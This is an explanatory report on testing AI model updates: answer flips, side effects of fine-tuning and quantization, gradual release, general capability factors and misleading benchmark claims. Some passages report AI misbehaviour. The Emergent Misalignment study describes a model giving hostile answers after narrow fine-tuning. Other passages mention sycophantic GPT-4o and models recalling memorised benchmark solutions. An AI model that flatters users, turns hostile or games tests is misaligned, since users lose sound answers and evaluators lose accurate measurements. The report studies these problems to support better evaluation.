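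A flip on a multiple-choice question matters to users only if it reflects a change they would notice. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' free-form answers on 80 two-part tasks. The 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02 out of 10 under the 4-bit scheme. In one task, the compressed model didn't start a story with the sentence it had been given. But the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81 under the same scheme. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in the grading, which could also explain part of the losses. They call flips only a warning that behaviour has changed.

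Replacing one model with its successor causes flips too. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 for the same tasks. On HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, accuracy was 72.74% with Llama 1 and 72.91% with Llama 2. But 10.27% of all items went from right to wrong, so about 10.44% went from wrong to right. The items that went from right to wrong were 14% of those Llama 1 had answered correctly. Sheng and Lu also measure flips as a share of previously correct answers, and flip rates from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

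Echterhoff and colleagues also propose reducing these losses by training the new fine-tuned model further. Where it predicts the next token wrongly, they pull its probabilities towards the old model's. Elsewhere, they keep its probabilities close to what they were before this extra training. For the Llama update on HellaSwag, this cut right-to-wrong flips from 10.27% to 6.10% and raised accuracy to 79.53%. The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one. On school mathematics, where the update had raised accuracy from 3% to 30%, the method barely reduced flips and lowered accuracy by 3 points.

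### Flips in current models

Those experiments scored each item once, so they can't separate lasting changes from luck. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 900 questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change remained significant after a correction for the number of questions. When they shuffled the version labels at random 1,000 times, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes at all. The real results did:

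| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
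| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

These rates are probably higher than most products would see, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Better-known tests such as MMLU-Pro had far fewer such questions.

The result in the last row also depends on the grading. The instruction-following test has a strict score and a loose one, which ignores some formatting differences. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under the strict score but only 0.04 points lower under the loose one, so nearly all of the loss was in formatting, as with the extra text around GPT-4's code.

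A team that runs each item once will often be wrong about which items changed. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on small open models in which single runs missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged ones. The contract team can use single runs to find suspicious questions, but it should rerun each of those perhaps ten times before concluding that the new version can no longer answer it.

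If a team could predict which questions would flip, it could send them to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs across five updates of open models. The new model's confidence was the most useful sign on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same text often helped. No sign worked best everywhere, and combining several rarely improved on the best one. Sending risky questions to the old model also requires keeping both models running.

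### What different kinds of update damage

Fine-tuning for one skill can help with related tasks and hurt more distant ones. In *Software Engineering LLMs*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 92-billion-parameter coding model that serves more than 100,000 developers at one company. They used 4,572 worked examples of refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. More than 96% of the tasks they generated for this purpose were simple renames. The new version, Refact-92B, rose from 43% to 61% on one refactoring benchmark and from 51.2% to 58.2% on another. It also gained 5.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing reported bugs.

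Building a new project from an empty folder was different. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this under four harnesses:

| Harness | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26.94% | 28.88% | +1.94 |
| OpenHands | 28.12% | 31.00% | +2.88 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 27.65% | 24.20% | −3.45 |
| OpenCode | 27.96% | 25.12% | −2.84 |

The average over the four harnesses fell by less than 0.4 points, so the average alone would have hidden both the gains and the losses. A team that used only OpenHands would have reported that the refactoring data also helped with new projects. The paper's plausible explanation is that refactoring and bug fixing both involve finding code and tracing what depends on it, while a new project needs a design.

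The four changes may be partly noise. Each score is an average of three runs, and Ebrahimi and colleagues report no significance test for the changes. On other benchmarks, they used a one-sided test, which can show that the new version is better but not that it is worse. A team looking for damage needs a two-sided test, or a one-sided test in the opposite direction.

Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *ReCatcher*, compared kinds of update more directly. Their software has two models write Python code for the same tasks, ten times each, and checks whether the code works, how well it is written, and how much time and memory it uses. They tested fine-tuning, new releases, and merging, which combines the weights of several models. The benchmarks were HumanEval+, with 164 short algorithm problems, and BigCodeBench, with 1,140 more practical tasks. Some of the largest changes were:

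| Update | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned on exercises in the language Kotlin | Syntax errors up 12.9 points (HumanEval+) | Incorrect code down 3.4 points (BigCodeBench) |
| CodeLlama, merged with the general model Llama 2 | Incorrect code up 18.7 points (HumanEval+); syntax errors up 30.8 points (BigCodeBench) | Incorrect code down 6.7 points (BigCodeBench) |
| DeepSeek-Coder, merged with other coding models | More memory used on 9.0% of tasks (BigCodeBench) | Incorrect code down 26.0 points (HumanEval+) |
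| GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced by GPT-4o | Missing imports or declarations up 51.6 points; incorrect code up 12.2 points (BigCodeBench) | Incorrect code down 4.2 points (HumanEval+) |
| GPT-4o replaced by GPT-4o mini | Slower code on 80.5% of tasks (HumanEval+) | Incorrect code down 11.4 points (BigCodeBench) |

Two examples of each kind of update are too few to show that fine-tuning generally causes syntax errors. Training on the Kotlin exercises is the more likely cause, since the test was in Python and DeepSeek-Coder also made slightly more syntax errors after that training. The missing imports may matter less than they seem to, because code without a needed import fails every test, yet a programmer can add it in seconds and some products could add it automatically.

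Further training on ordinary text can do much greater damage. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) continued training a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on recent text to update its knowledge. Its accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 38.8%, although the new text had little to do with mathematics. Mixing in older text is a common precaution, but it lowered the score further, to 6.8%. A schedule that brought back each example according to how well the model still predicted it gave a score of 76.7%. These figures come from one training run per method. Training a chat model on plain text can also disrupt its answer format, so some of the drop may come from formatting rather than a loss of arithmetic ability.

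Narrow fine-tuning can even change a model's general behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect didn't appear when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a security class. Later studies produced similar changes with other narrow data, such as bad medical advice. Tests about contracts wouldn't reveal an effect like this, so the contract team should include a few dozen general questions in its regression suite.

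### Looking for effects that nobody predicted

The team can start from the mechanism of the change. Fine-tuning may teach a model any habit that all the training examples share, including habits the team never intended. The invented team can list what its 3,000 examples have in common and ask where each habit would do harm:

| What the training examples share | Possible side effect | Where to look |
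|---|---|---|
| The contract always settles the question | The assistant stops admitting that a contract is silent | Questions that the contract doesn't answer |
| Every example is a single question | It loses track of longer conversations | The fifth question in a conversation |
| All answers have a similar length | It gives the same length whatever the user asks for | Requests for one sentence or a full summary |
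| All contracts are leases | It uses the rules of leases elsewhere | Supply agreements with similar wording |

The team should first test the effects that are most harmful and most likely. A wrong answer about a contract that doesn't address the customer's question could cost the customer money, while an overly long answer would only annoy them.

A general checklist can help find risks that have no obvious connection to the training data. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists six categories: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, leaks of private data, bias, instability when something changes, and deliberate misuse. For the contract assistant, out-of-scope advice might include telling a tenant to withhold rent. A checklist like this could have prompted OpenAI to test for sycophancy only if someone had thought of sycophancy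 as harmful advice, so it supplements other methods but can't replace them.

You can compare the two versions' outputs without predicting what the change will affect. The contract team can run both versions on 1,000 past customer questions, with the customers' permission, and doesn't need to know the right answers. A program can compare simple properties, such as answer length, the number of clauses cited, and how often the answers say "yes" or "the contract doesn't say". If the share of "yes" answers falls from 48% to 41%, a lawyer can read the answers that changed and decide which version was right.

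Some outputs differ between runs even when the model hasn't changed. For two models that make decisions, *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that restarting the serving software for the 4-bit versions changed up to 20 decisions for one model and 22 for the other, while quantization changed 139 and 136, respectively. The amount of noise varied between models and levels of precision, so the team should measure it on its own system by running the old version twice.

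Teams with access to a model's probabilities can detect smaller shifts. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. The share of positions at which the most probable next token changed was close to the total variation between the original model and the altered copy. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each token. If the old model gives two tokens 60% and 40%, and the new one gives 45% and 55%, the total variation is (0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15. Teams can calculate total variation without knowing the correct answers, but it includes harmless changes of wording along with serious changes.

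People still have to read some of the responses. If a side effect appears in 2% of them, someone who reads 100 at random has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in 0.2%, the chance is only 18%. The team can improve its odds by also reading the pairs of answers that differ most.

Readers may also sense a problem they cannot name, as OpenAI's testers did. When a lawyer says that the new assistant "sounds too sure", the contract team can ask the lawyer for three examples and write 50 similar questions, half of them with no certain answer. This takes a day or two and gives the team a score to weigh against its other scores.

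### Gradual release and monitoring

Users eventually revealed the damage in all four cases from OpenAI and Anthropic. A gradual release limits how many people are affected before that happens. The team gives the new version to a small share of users, watches for problems, and expands the release if it finds none. Anthropic now promises gradual releases and a waiting period for any change that could make Claude Code less intelligent. It will also have more of its staff use exactly the same version as customers.

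Monitoring works best with a lot of traffic. Suppose customers complain about 1% of answers, and a fault in the new version raises that to 1.5%. The company needs about 7,700 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A product with a million users could collect that many within hours. If the contract assistant answers 200 questions a day, half of them with the new version, the comparison would take eleven weeks. A small company therefore has to rely more on tests and reading responses, and should treat a single detailed complaint as a reason to investigate.

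What the team monitors matters as much as how much it monitors, because ratings alone would have favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o. The contract team could also count how often users repeat a question or lawyers overrule the assistant. It should record the version, prompt and settings used for every answer. It should also compare complaints within groups, such as long conversations or returning users, because a fault that affects 5% of sessions can double complaints in those sessions while raising the total by only 5%.

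If a wrong answer could do serious harm, such as making a tenant lose a home, even a small group of users shouldn't be exposed to it. The team can first run the new version in the background on real questions and show customers only the old version's answers. It also needs to keep the old weights, prompt and software together so that it can restore the old version quickly.

### The cost of a broad regression suite

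Running a broad suite is cheap compared with writing one. If the contract team has 40 tests of 300 questions each, one run of the new version produces 12,000 responses and costs $1,200 at an assumed ten cents per response. Public benchmarks can supply many of the general tests, so the lawyers can concentrate on writing the contract tests.

Testing agents costs more because each task takes many steps, but replaying stored material can save money. In *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied small programs that tell a model where to zoom in on a screenshot before it clicks. After switching to a larger Claude model, they could either rerun each program in full, at two to four requests per task, or show the new model the images the old one had selected, at one request. Replaying the images led to decisions at least as good as those from a limited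 number of full reruns. But no program clearly went from helpful to harmful after the switch, so the study can't show whether replay would catch that kind of change, which matters most.

False alarms are the larger problem. If the 40 tests are independent and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant loss by luck, a harmless release has a 64% chance (1 − 0.975⁴⁰) of setting off at least one false alarm. Engineers who spend two days investigating each one may start to ignore the alarms.

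A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more damage. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting a particular loss, a full correction for 40 comparisons lowers that chance to about 33%. The team would do better to keep the ordinary threshold and repeat any failed test with new questions. This gives a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of confirming the loss, and a false alarm occurs in both rounds in only about one in 40 releases.

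A suite can also fail by missing a decline in the model. Atreya and colleagues gave a second, weaker model the same kinds of further training, and its scores on four general benchmarks hardly changed. On two of them, the model had been close to guessing from the start, so its scores had little room to fall. The contract team should remove such tests from its suite, since they cost money and would barely change even if the model got much worse.

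How often to run the suite depends on how much damage the change could do. New weights can affect anything, and a loss like the one on GSM8K would be obvious in a single run of a few hundred questions. Anthropic now runs a broad suite for each model after every change to Claude Code's system prompt, even though prompt changes look safer. The contract team could run 200 varied questions after every change and the whole suite before each release. For a change to how the product stores conversations, the team would learn more from one test that returns to a conversation after two hours than from another thousand single questions.

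## If benchmark scores rise together, are separate tests needed?

Building a targeted test, control items and a regression suite takes a lot of work, and there is a serious argument that most of it is redundant. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks look unrelated. If science and programming scores largely predict how well a model handles long contracts, the hypothetical contract team could use a free published index instead of paying lawyers to write 400 questions.

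The index might even be the better measure, because an index built from thousands of questions is much less noisy than the team's score on 400, which has a standard error of 2 to 3 points. And if distant-clause scores matched the index almost perfectly across models, the test's construct validity would be in doubt, because the test might be measuring overall ability rather than the ability to combine clauses.

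Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models, with at least five models in common between every two benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. So benchmarks in different categories agreed nearly as well as benchmarks in the same category. (Epoch AI's notes on its analysis swap the two medians and count 15 benchmarks, which looks like a slip.)

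### How researchers find a general factor

A general capability factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across benchmarks. Researchers look for one with two related methods, principal component analysis and factor analysis. Five invented models are enough to show how both work:

| Model | Science | Mathematics | Programming | Office tasks | Average |
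|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 31 | 29 | 25 | 30 |
| B | 33 | 35 | 45 | 47 | 40 |
| C | 48 | 52 | 48 | 52 | 50 |
| D | 65 | 67 | 53 | 55 | 60 |
| E | 69 | 65 | 75 | 71 | 70 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most between models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always increase the variation. Here the resulting weights are 0.5 for each benchmark, so the first component is twice the average.

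The first component accounts for 91% of the variation in the scores. Each of the four columns has a mean of 50, and the squares of the scores' distances from their column means add up to 4,416. The first component's distances from its own mean are −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40, and their squares add up to 4,000, which is 91% of 4,416.

The second component accounts for another 8% of the variance and has weights of 0.5 for programming and office tasks and −0.5 for science and mathematics. It separates model B, which averages 46 on programming and office tasks and 34 on science and mathematics, from model D, which averages 54 and 66.

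Factor analysis starts from an equation for how scores arise:

z = λf + ε

Here z is a model's score on one benchmark, rescaled so that all benchmarks have the same mean and spread, and f is the model's general capability. The loading, λ, is how strongly the score depends on f, and ε is everything specific to the benchmark, such as a strict answer format. If one factor explains everything that two benchmarks share, their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

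In the invented table, the best-fitting single factor has a loading of 0.935 on every benchmark, which predicts a correlation of 0.935² = 0.87 for every pair. The actual correlations are 0.97 between science and mathematics and between programming and office tasks, and 0.81 to 0.84 for the other pairs. One factor therefore describes the table well but misses the difference between B and D. It explains 87% of the variance, less than the first component's 91%, because a component also captures some of the variation specific to single benchmarks.

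Both methods produce dimensions even from random numbers. Researchers therefore often run a parallel analysis, which keeps a dimension only if it is larger than random data of the same shape would usually produce.

### The evidence for one factor

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591 models from Hugging Face after removing near-duplicates from an initial 3,862. Scores on the 12 tests were all positively correlated with each other. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human cognitive tests. A general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

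However, nine of the 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, and three of those correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this narrow range of tests may have inflated the factor. They had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath it, such as reasoning and mathematical knowledge, but found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading.

Newer models and more varied tests give a similar result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

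*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the first component explains 90% of the variance in scores on five benchmarks. It also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. Some of its correlations are based on as few as five models, so neither figure is very precise.

The Epoch Capabilities Index summarizes each model's benchmark scores in a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is predicted to score 50%. The paper fits this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.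 On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained an average of 81% of the variance in scores.

Ho and colleagues say that capability is not really one number and that they assumed it was for simplicity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted under this assumption on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

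### The evidence for more than one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* separates the variation in benchmark scores into components. The first, a general dimension, has positive weights on all the main benchmarks and accounts for about half the variance. The second, which describes a pattern in the remaining variance, has positive weights on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on the second component are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

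This second component is only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from similar models. But the component fits what is publicly known about Anthropic's focus on coding agents, and it matches the direction of the errors that Ho and colleagues found.

In an earlier, much smaller study of 29 models on 27 tasks, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The number of factors is uncertain because the study included so few models.

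In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. The study covers 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and reasoning problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but far from all of it.

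A standard factor analysis of the same data gave one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance, the variance that the factors explain together. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence the capabilities directly and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. It produced three sizeable factors, with 41%, 36% and 14%. The S-shaped curve accounts for nearly all of this change, since using the curve without size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. The result is therefore little evidence that accounting for size breaks up the general factor. The structured capabilities model also predicted held-out tasks somewhat better than a method based on principal components, though the difference was not statistically significant.

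The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on choices that have little to do with the models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) shows that it also depends on how one defines a separate capability. Zhu took scores on 12 benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026, including four "economic" benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12. Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data, then tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something the other eight do not.

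In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the four economic benchmarks formed their own factor after adjusting for release date. They did not, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, but so did a hard coding test and a test of broad knowledge, so that factor was not purely economic.

The predictive test hides one economic benchmark and predicts its scores from the other 11. The plain average of the 11 explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the prediction error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), so the average loses some useful information. This result depends on the prediction method, because the plain average did better with methods based on decision trees. Those methods fitted the data worse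 overall, however. The advantage of three factors was at least as large for the eight non-economic benchmarks, so it is not limited to economic ones.

The two results are compatible. With 96 configurations, a second factor has to be quite large before parallel analysis keeps it, but a much smaller one can detectably improve a prediction. The predictive result is more useful for deciding whether to build a new test. The average of other benchmarks left 23% of the variance unexplained, even with three similar economic benchmarks among the predictors. Scores on a test of something less familiar would probably be harder to predict.

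Haznitrama and colleagues found that, across six models, scores on a visual pattern puzzle had a correlation of 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract puzzles, but only 0.09 with the average of 11 general benchmarks. This could be due to chance, because six models are very few and they compared several pairs of tests.

### Comparing models and testing one change

On balance, this evidence supports a strong general factor and some smaller dimensions. But it all comes from comparing different models, whereas the contract team is comparing two versions of one model.

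Models differ in size, training data and release date, and each of these affects many scores at once. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half the variation in the general factor. Epoch AI cites a benchmark with results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. The contract team's fine-tuning adds 3,000 training examples and doesn't change the model's size, so most of the factors that produce the correlations stay fixed.

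In the factor equation, a change to a model can raise f, which lifts every score in proportion to its loading, or it can raise ε for one benchmark, which lifts only that score. Correlations show how much f and ε vary among released models, but not which of them a particular change will move, so correlations alone don't show that separate tests are unnecessary. Similarly, taller adults tend to weigh more, but gaining weight doesn't make an adult taller.

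Suppose that the team started from model C in the invented table, and that all five models have also taken the distant-clause test:

| Model | Average of the four benchmarks | Distant-clause test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 60 |
| C after fine-tuning | 50 | 66 |
| D | 60 | 75 |
| E | 70 | 80 |

Across the five original models, the correlation between the two columns is 0.99, well above the average correlation in any of the studies of real benchmarks. The best-fit line rises by 1.15 points on the distant-clause test for each one-point rise in the average. Because the fine-tuning left the average at 50, the line predicts a distant-clause score of 60 both before and after, so it misses the whole 6-point gain.

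Adding the fine-tuned version to the data lowers the correlation only from 0.99 to 0.98. The correlation would also be 0.98 if the fine-tuning had lowered the distant-clause score from 60 to 54. The correlation across models can therefore be nearly perfect whether any one update raises a score, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

The average is still useful as a rough control. If the fine-tuning had raised general capability, a 6-point gain on distant clauses would usually come with a gain of about 5 points (6/1.15) on the average. If the average stays flat, the improvement was probably narrow, which is what the team wanted.

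### What single changes do to other scores

Whether real changes tend to be narrow is an empirical question. Epoch AI describes two extreme explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can improve performance only by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because developers do all of it for every new model. Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI considers the second component it found slight evidence for the contingent world.

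Changing one capability and measuring the others is a better way to tell them apart than correlating scores across models. Several groups have done this by training models on mathematics alone. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems steadily improved results on four mathematics benchmarks that were not in the training data. However, it barely affected results on programming and science questions, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A team that knew only the correlations across models would have expected all of these scores to rise.

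Other experiments found more transfer, depending on the training method. Chen and He (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, tested models on five mathematical and eight general reasoning benchmarks. Training on long chains of reasoning and reinforcement learning both improved general reasoning, while training on short worked solutions often made it worse.

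*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open models that do well at mathematics and found that only some had also improved in other areas. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually improved elsewhere, while those fine-tuned on worked solutions usually did not. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) describes the fine-tuned models' results outside mathematics as irregular, with sharp gains in a few skills and scores below the starting point in others.

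These studies disagree about how far reinforcement learning on one subject carries over to others, perhaps because they used different models and tests. They agree that training on one subject can raise, lower or not change scores on another. The contract team's method, fine-tuning on a few thousand short answers, most resembles the kind of training that transferred worst, so the team has particular reason to test the model on both distant clauses and everything else.

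### When a general index is enough

The objection is strongest when the change is to a new, larger base model. Such a model usually has more parameters, newer data and better training, and these same differences produce the correlations. If its index is far above the old model's, it will probably also be better at combining distant clauses. The contract team could reasonably use an index to narrow 20 candidate models to four, then run its own test on those.

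An index is less helpful when the candidates have similar general capability. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.9 with general capability across all models, but general capability varies only a third as much among the models the team is considering. If the part of the score specific to the test varies as much as before, the correlation among these candidates drops to about 0.57. Zhu notes that a leaderboard of models released months apart ranks them largely by something that correlates with release date, which is little help to a buyer comparing models from the same month.

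Even a company's newer model can go against the general trend. In Xu and Wu's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 on Olympiad mathematics.

Correlations between benchmark scores across models give almost no information about the effect, good or bad, of a prompt edit, a new tool or a narrow fine-tune. They are somewhat more informative about a change in reasoning effort, which may affect many tasks but by different amounts.

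## How do unrelated benchmark gains come to be reported as progress?

A report on a model change can mislead people even if every score in it is correct. The hypothetical contract team could fine-tune its assistant to combine distant clauses, notice that the assistant's score on a public science benchmark went up, and announce better legal reasoning. The higher science score would be almost no evidence that the assistant now connects clause 8 with clause 41.

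There are at least five ways for a team to end up with such a report:

- It has no test of the intended capability, so it reports a convenient benchmark instead.
- It runs many tests and reports the ones that improved.
- It tests several versions privately and publishes only the best score.
- It compares models that ran with different harnesses, prompts or reasoning effort.
- It gives a general improvement a specific name, such as "safety" or "legal reasoning".

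None of these requires dishonesty. A team that sincerely believes in its change will tend to see the rising scores as the meaningful ones.

### A convenient test in place of the missing one

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of making this claim without adequate evidence.

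According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on its customers' kind of writing. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and published it for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. They had also published results for other kinds of text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

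The FTC called 53% the "accuracy rate" when it announced the case, but accuracy also counts the human texts that the model correctly recognises. If the 53.2% and 74.5% figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model recognised about 96% of the human texts, because (53.2 + 95.8)/2 = 74.5. An accuracy of 74.5% is much better than a coin toss, the complaint's comparison, but far below 98.3%.

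Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order 3–0. Workado may not make claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) adds that Workado must describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

The contract team would make the same mistake if it tested its assistant only on leases and advertised the score for "contracts".

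### A standard test that stopped measuring progress

A good benchmark can become a poor measure while people still report it. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports, in August 2024. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how its scores became a regular part of launch announcements, sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI.

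In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Its report *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required function names or features that the task description never mentioned.

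The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, but even if all the others were sound, about 82 of the 500 problems would be flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

There was more room for scores to rise without the models becoming more capable, because a model could pass flawed problems by recalling the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and got each of them to reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. This shows that all three had seen some of the material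 in training, but the probes didn't measure how much it had raised their scores.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the public set. Some of the broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete solutions, so not all of these passes are evidence of memorisation.

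Ganhotra complains that laboratories mention signs of memorisation in footnotes but keep publishing the scores. He wants every published score to come with an audit trail covering what reviewers checked and removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, how the creators limited leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI hasn't published which tasks it considers broken, so outsiders can't calculate that second score for either benchmark.

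### One good result out of twenty

Suppose the contract team runs 20 public benchmarks after a fine-tune that has no effect on any of them. Each has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" rise by luck. If the benchmarks are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.95²⁰ = 35.8%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. There is a 26% chance of two or more. (The 5% counts only rises. If the team uses a two-sided test, half of the false alarms are falls, and the chance of at least one rise is about 40%.)

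A gain that arises by chance can also be sizeable. If the model change has no effect and each benchmark difference has a standard error of 2 points, the largest of 20 differences will average about 3.7 points, which many teams would report as progress.

Benchmark scores often rise and fall together, which lowers the chance that at least one will rise by luck. But when one does rise by luck, others are more likely to rise with it, so three rising scores aren't necessarily three independent pieces of evidence. Someone who reads about a single improved benchmark can't judge either effect without knowing how many benchmarks the team ran.

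### The best of several private versions

A team can also select among versions of its model. Suppose the contract team trains eight equally good versions, tests them all on the same 400 questions and reports the highest score. With the noise in the earlier example, that score will be about 2 points too high on average. Retesting the selected version on new questions would remove this bias.

The best-known dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns millions of these votes into ratings. A 100-point lead over another model corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes between the two.

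*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the Arena in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google had tested ten between January and March. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release. Singh and colleagues point out that the highest of several noisy ratings will, on average, exceed any one version's true rating, even if all the versions are equally good.

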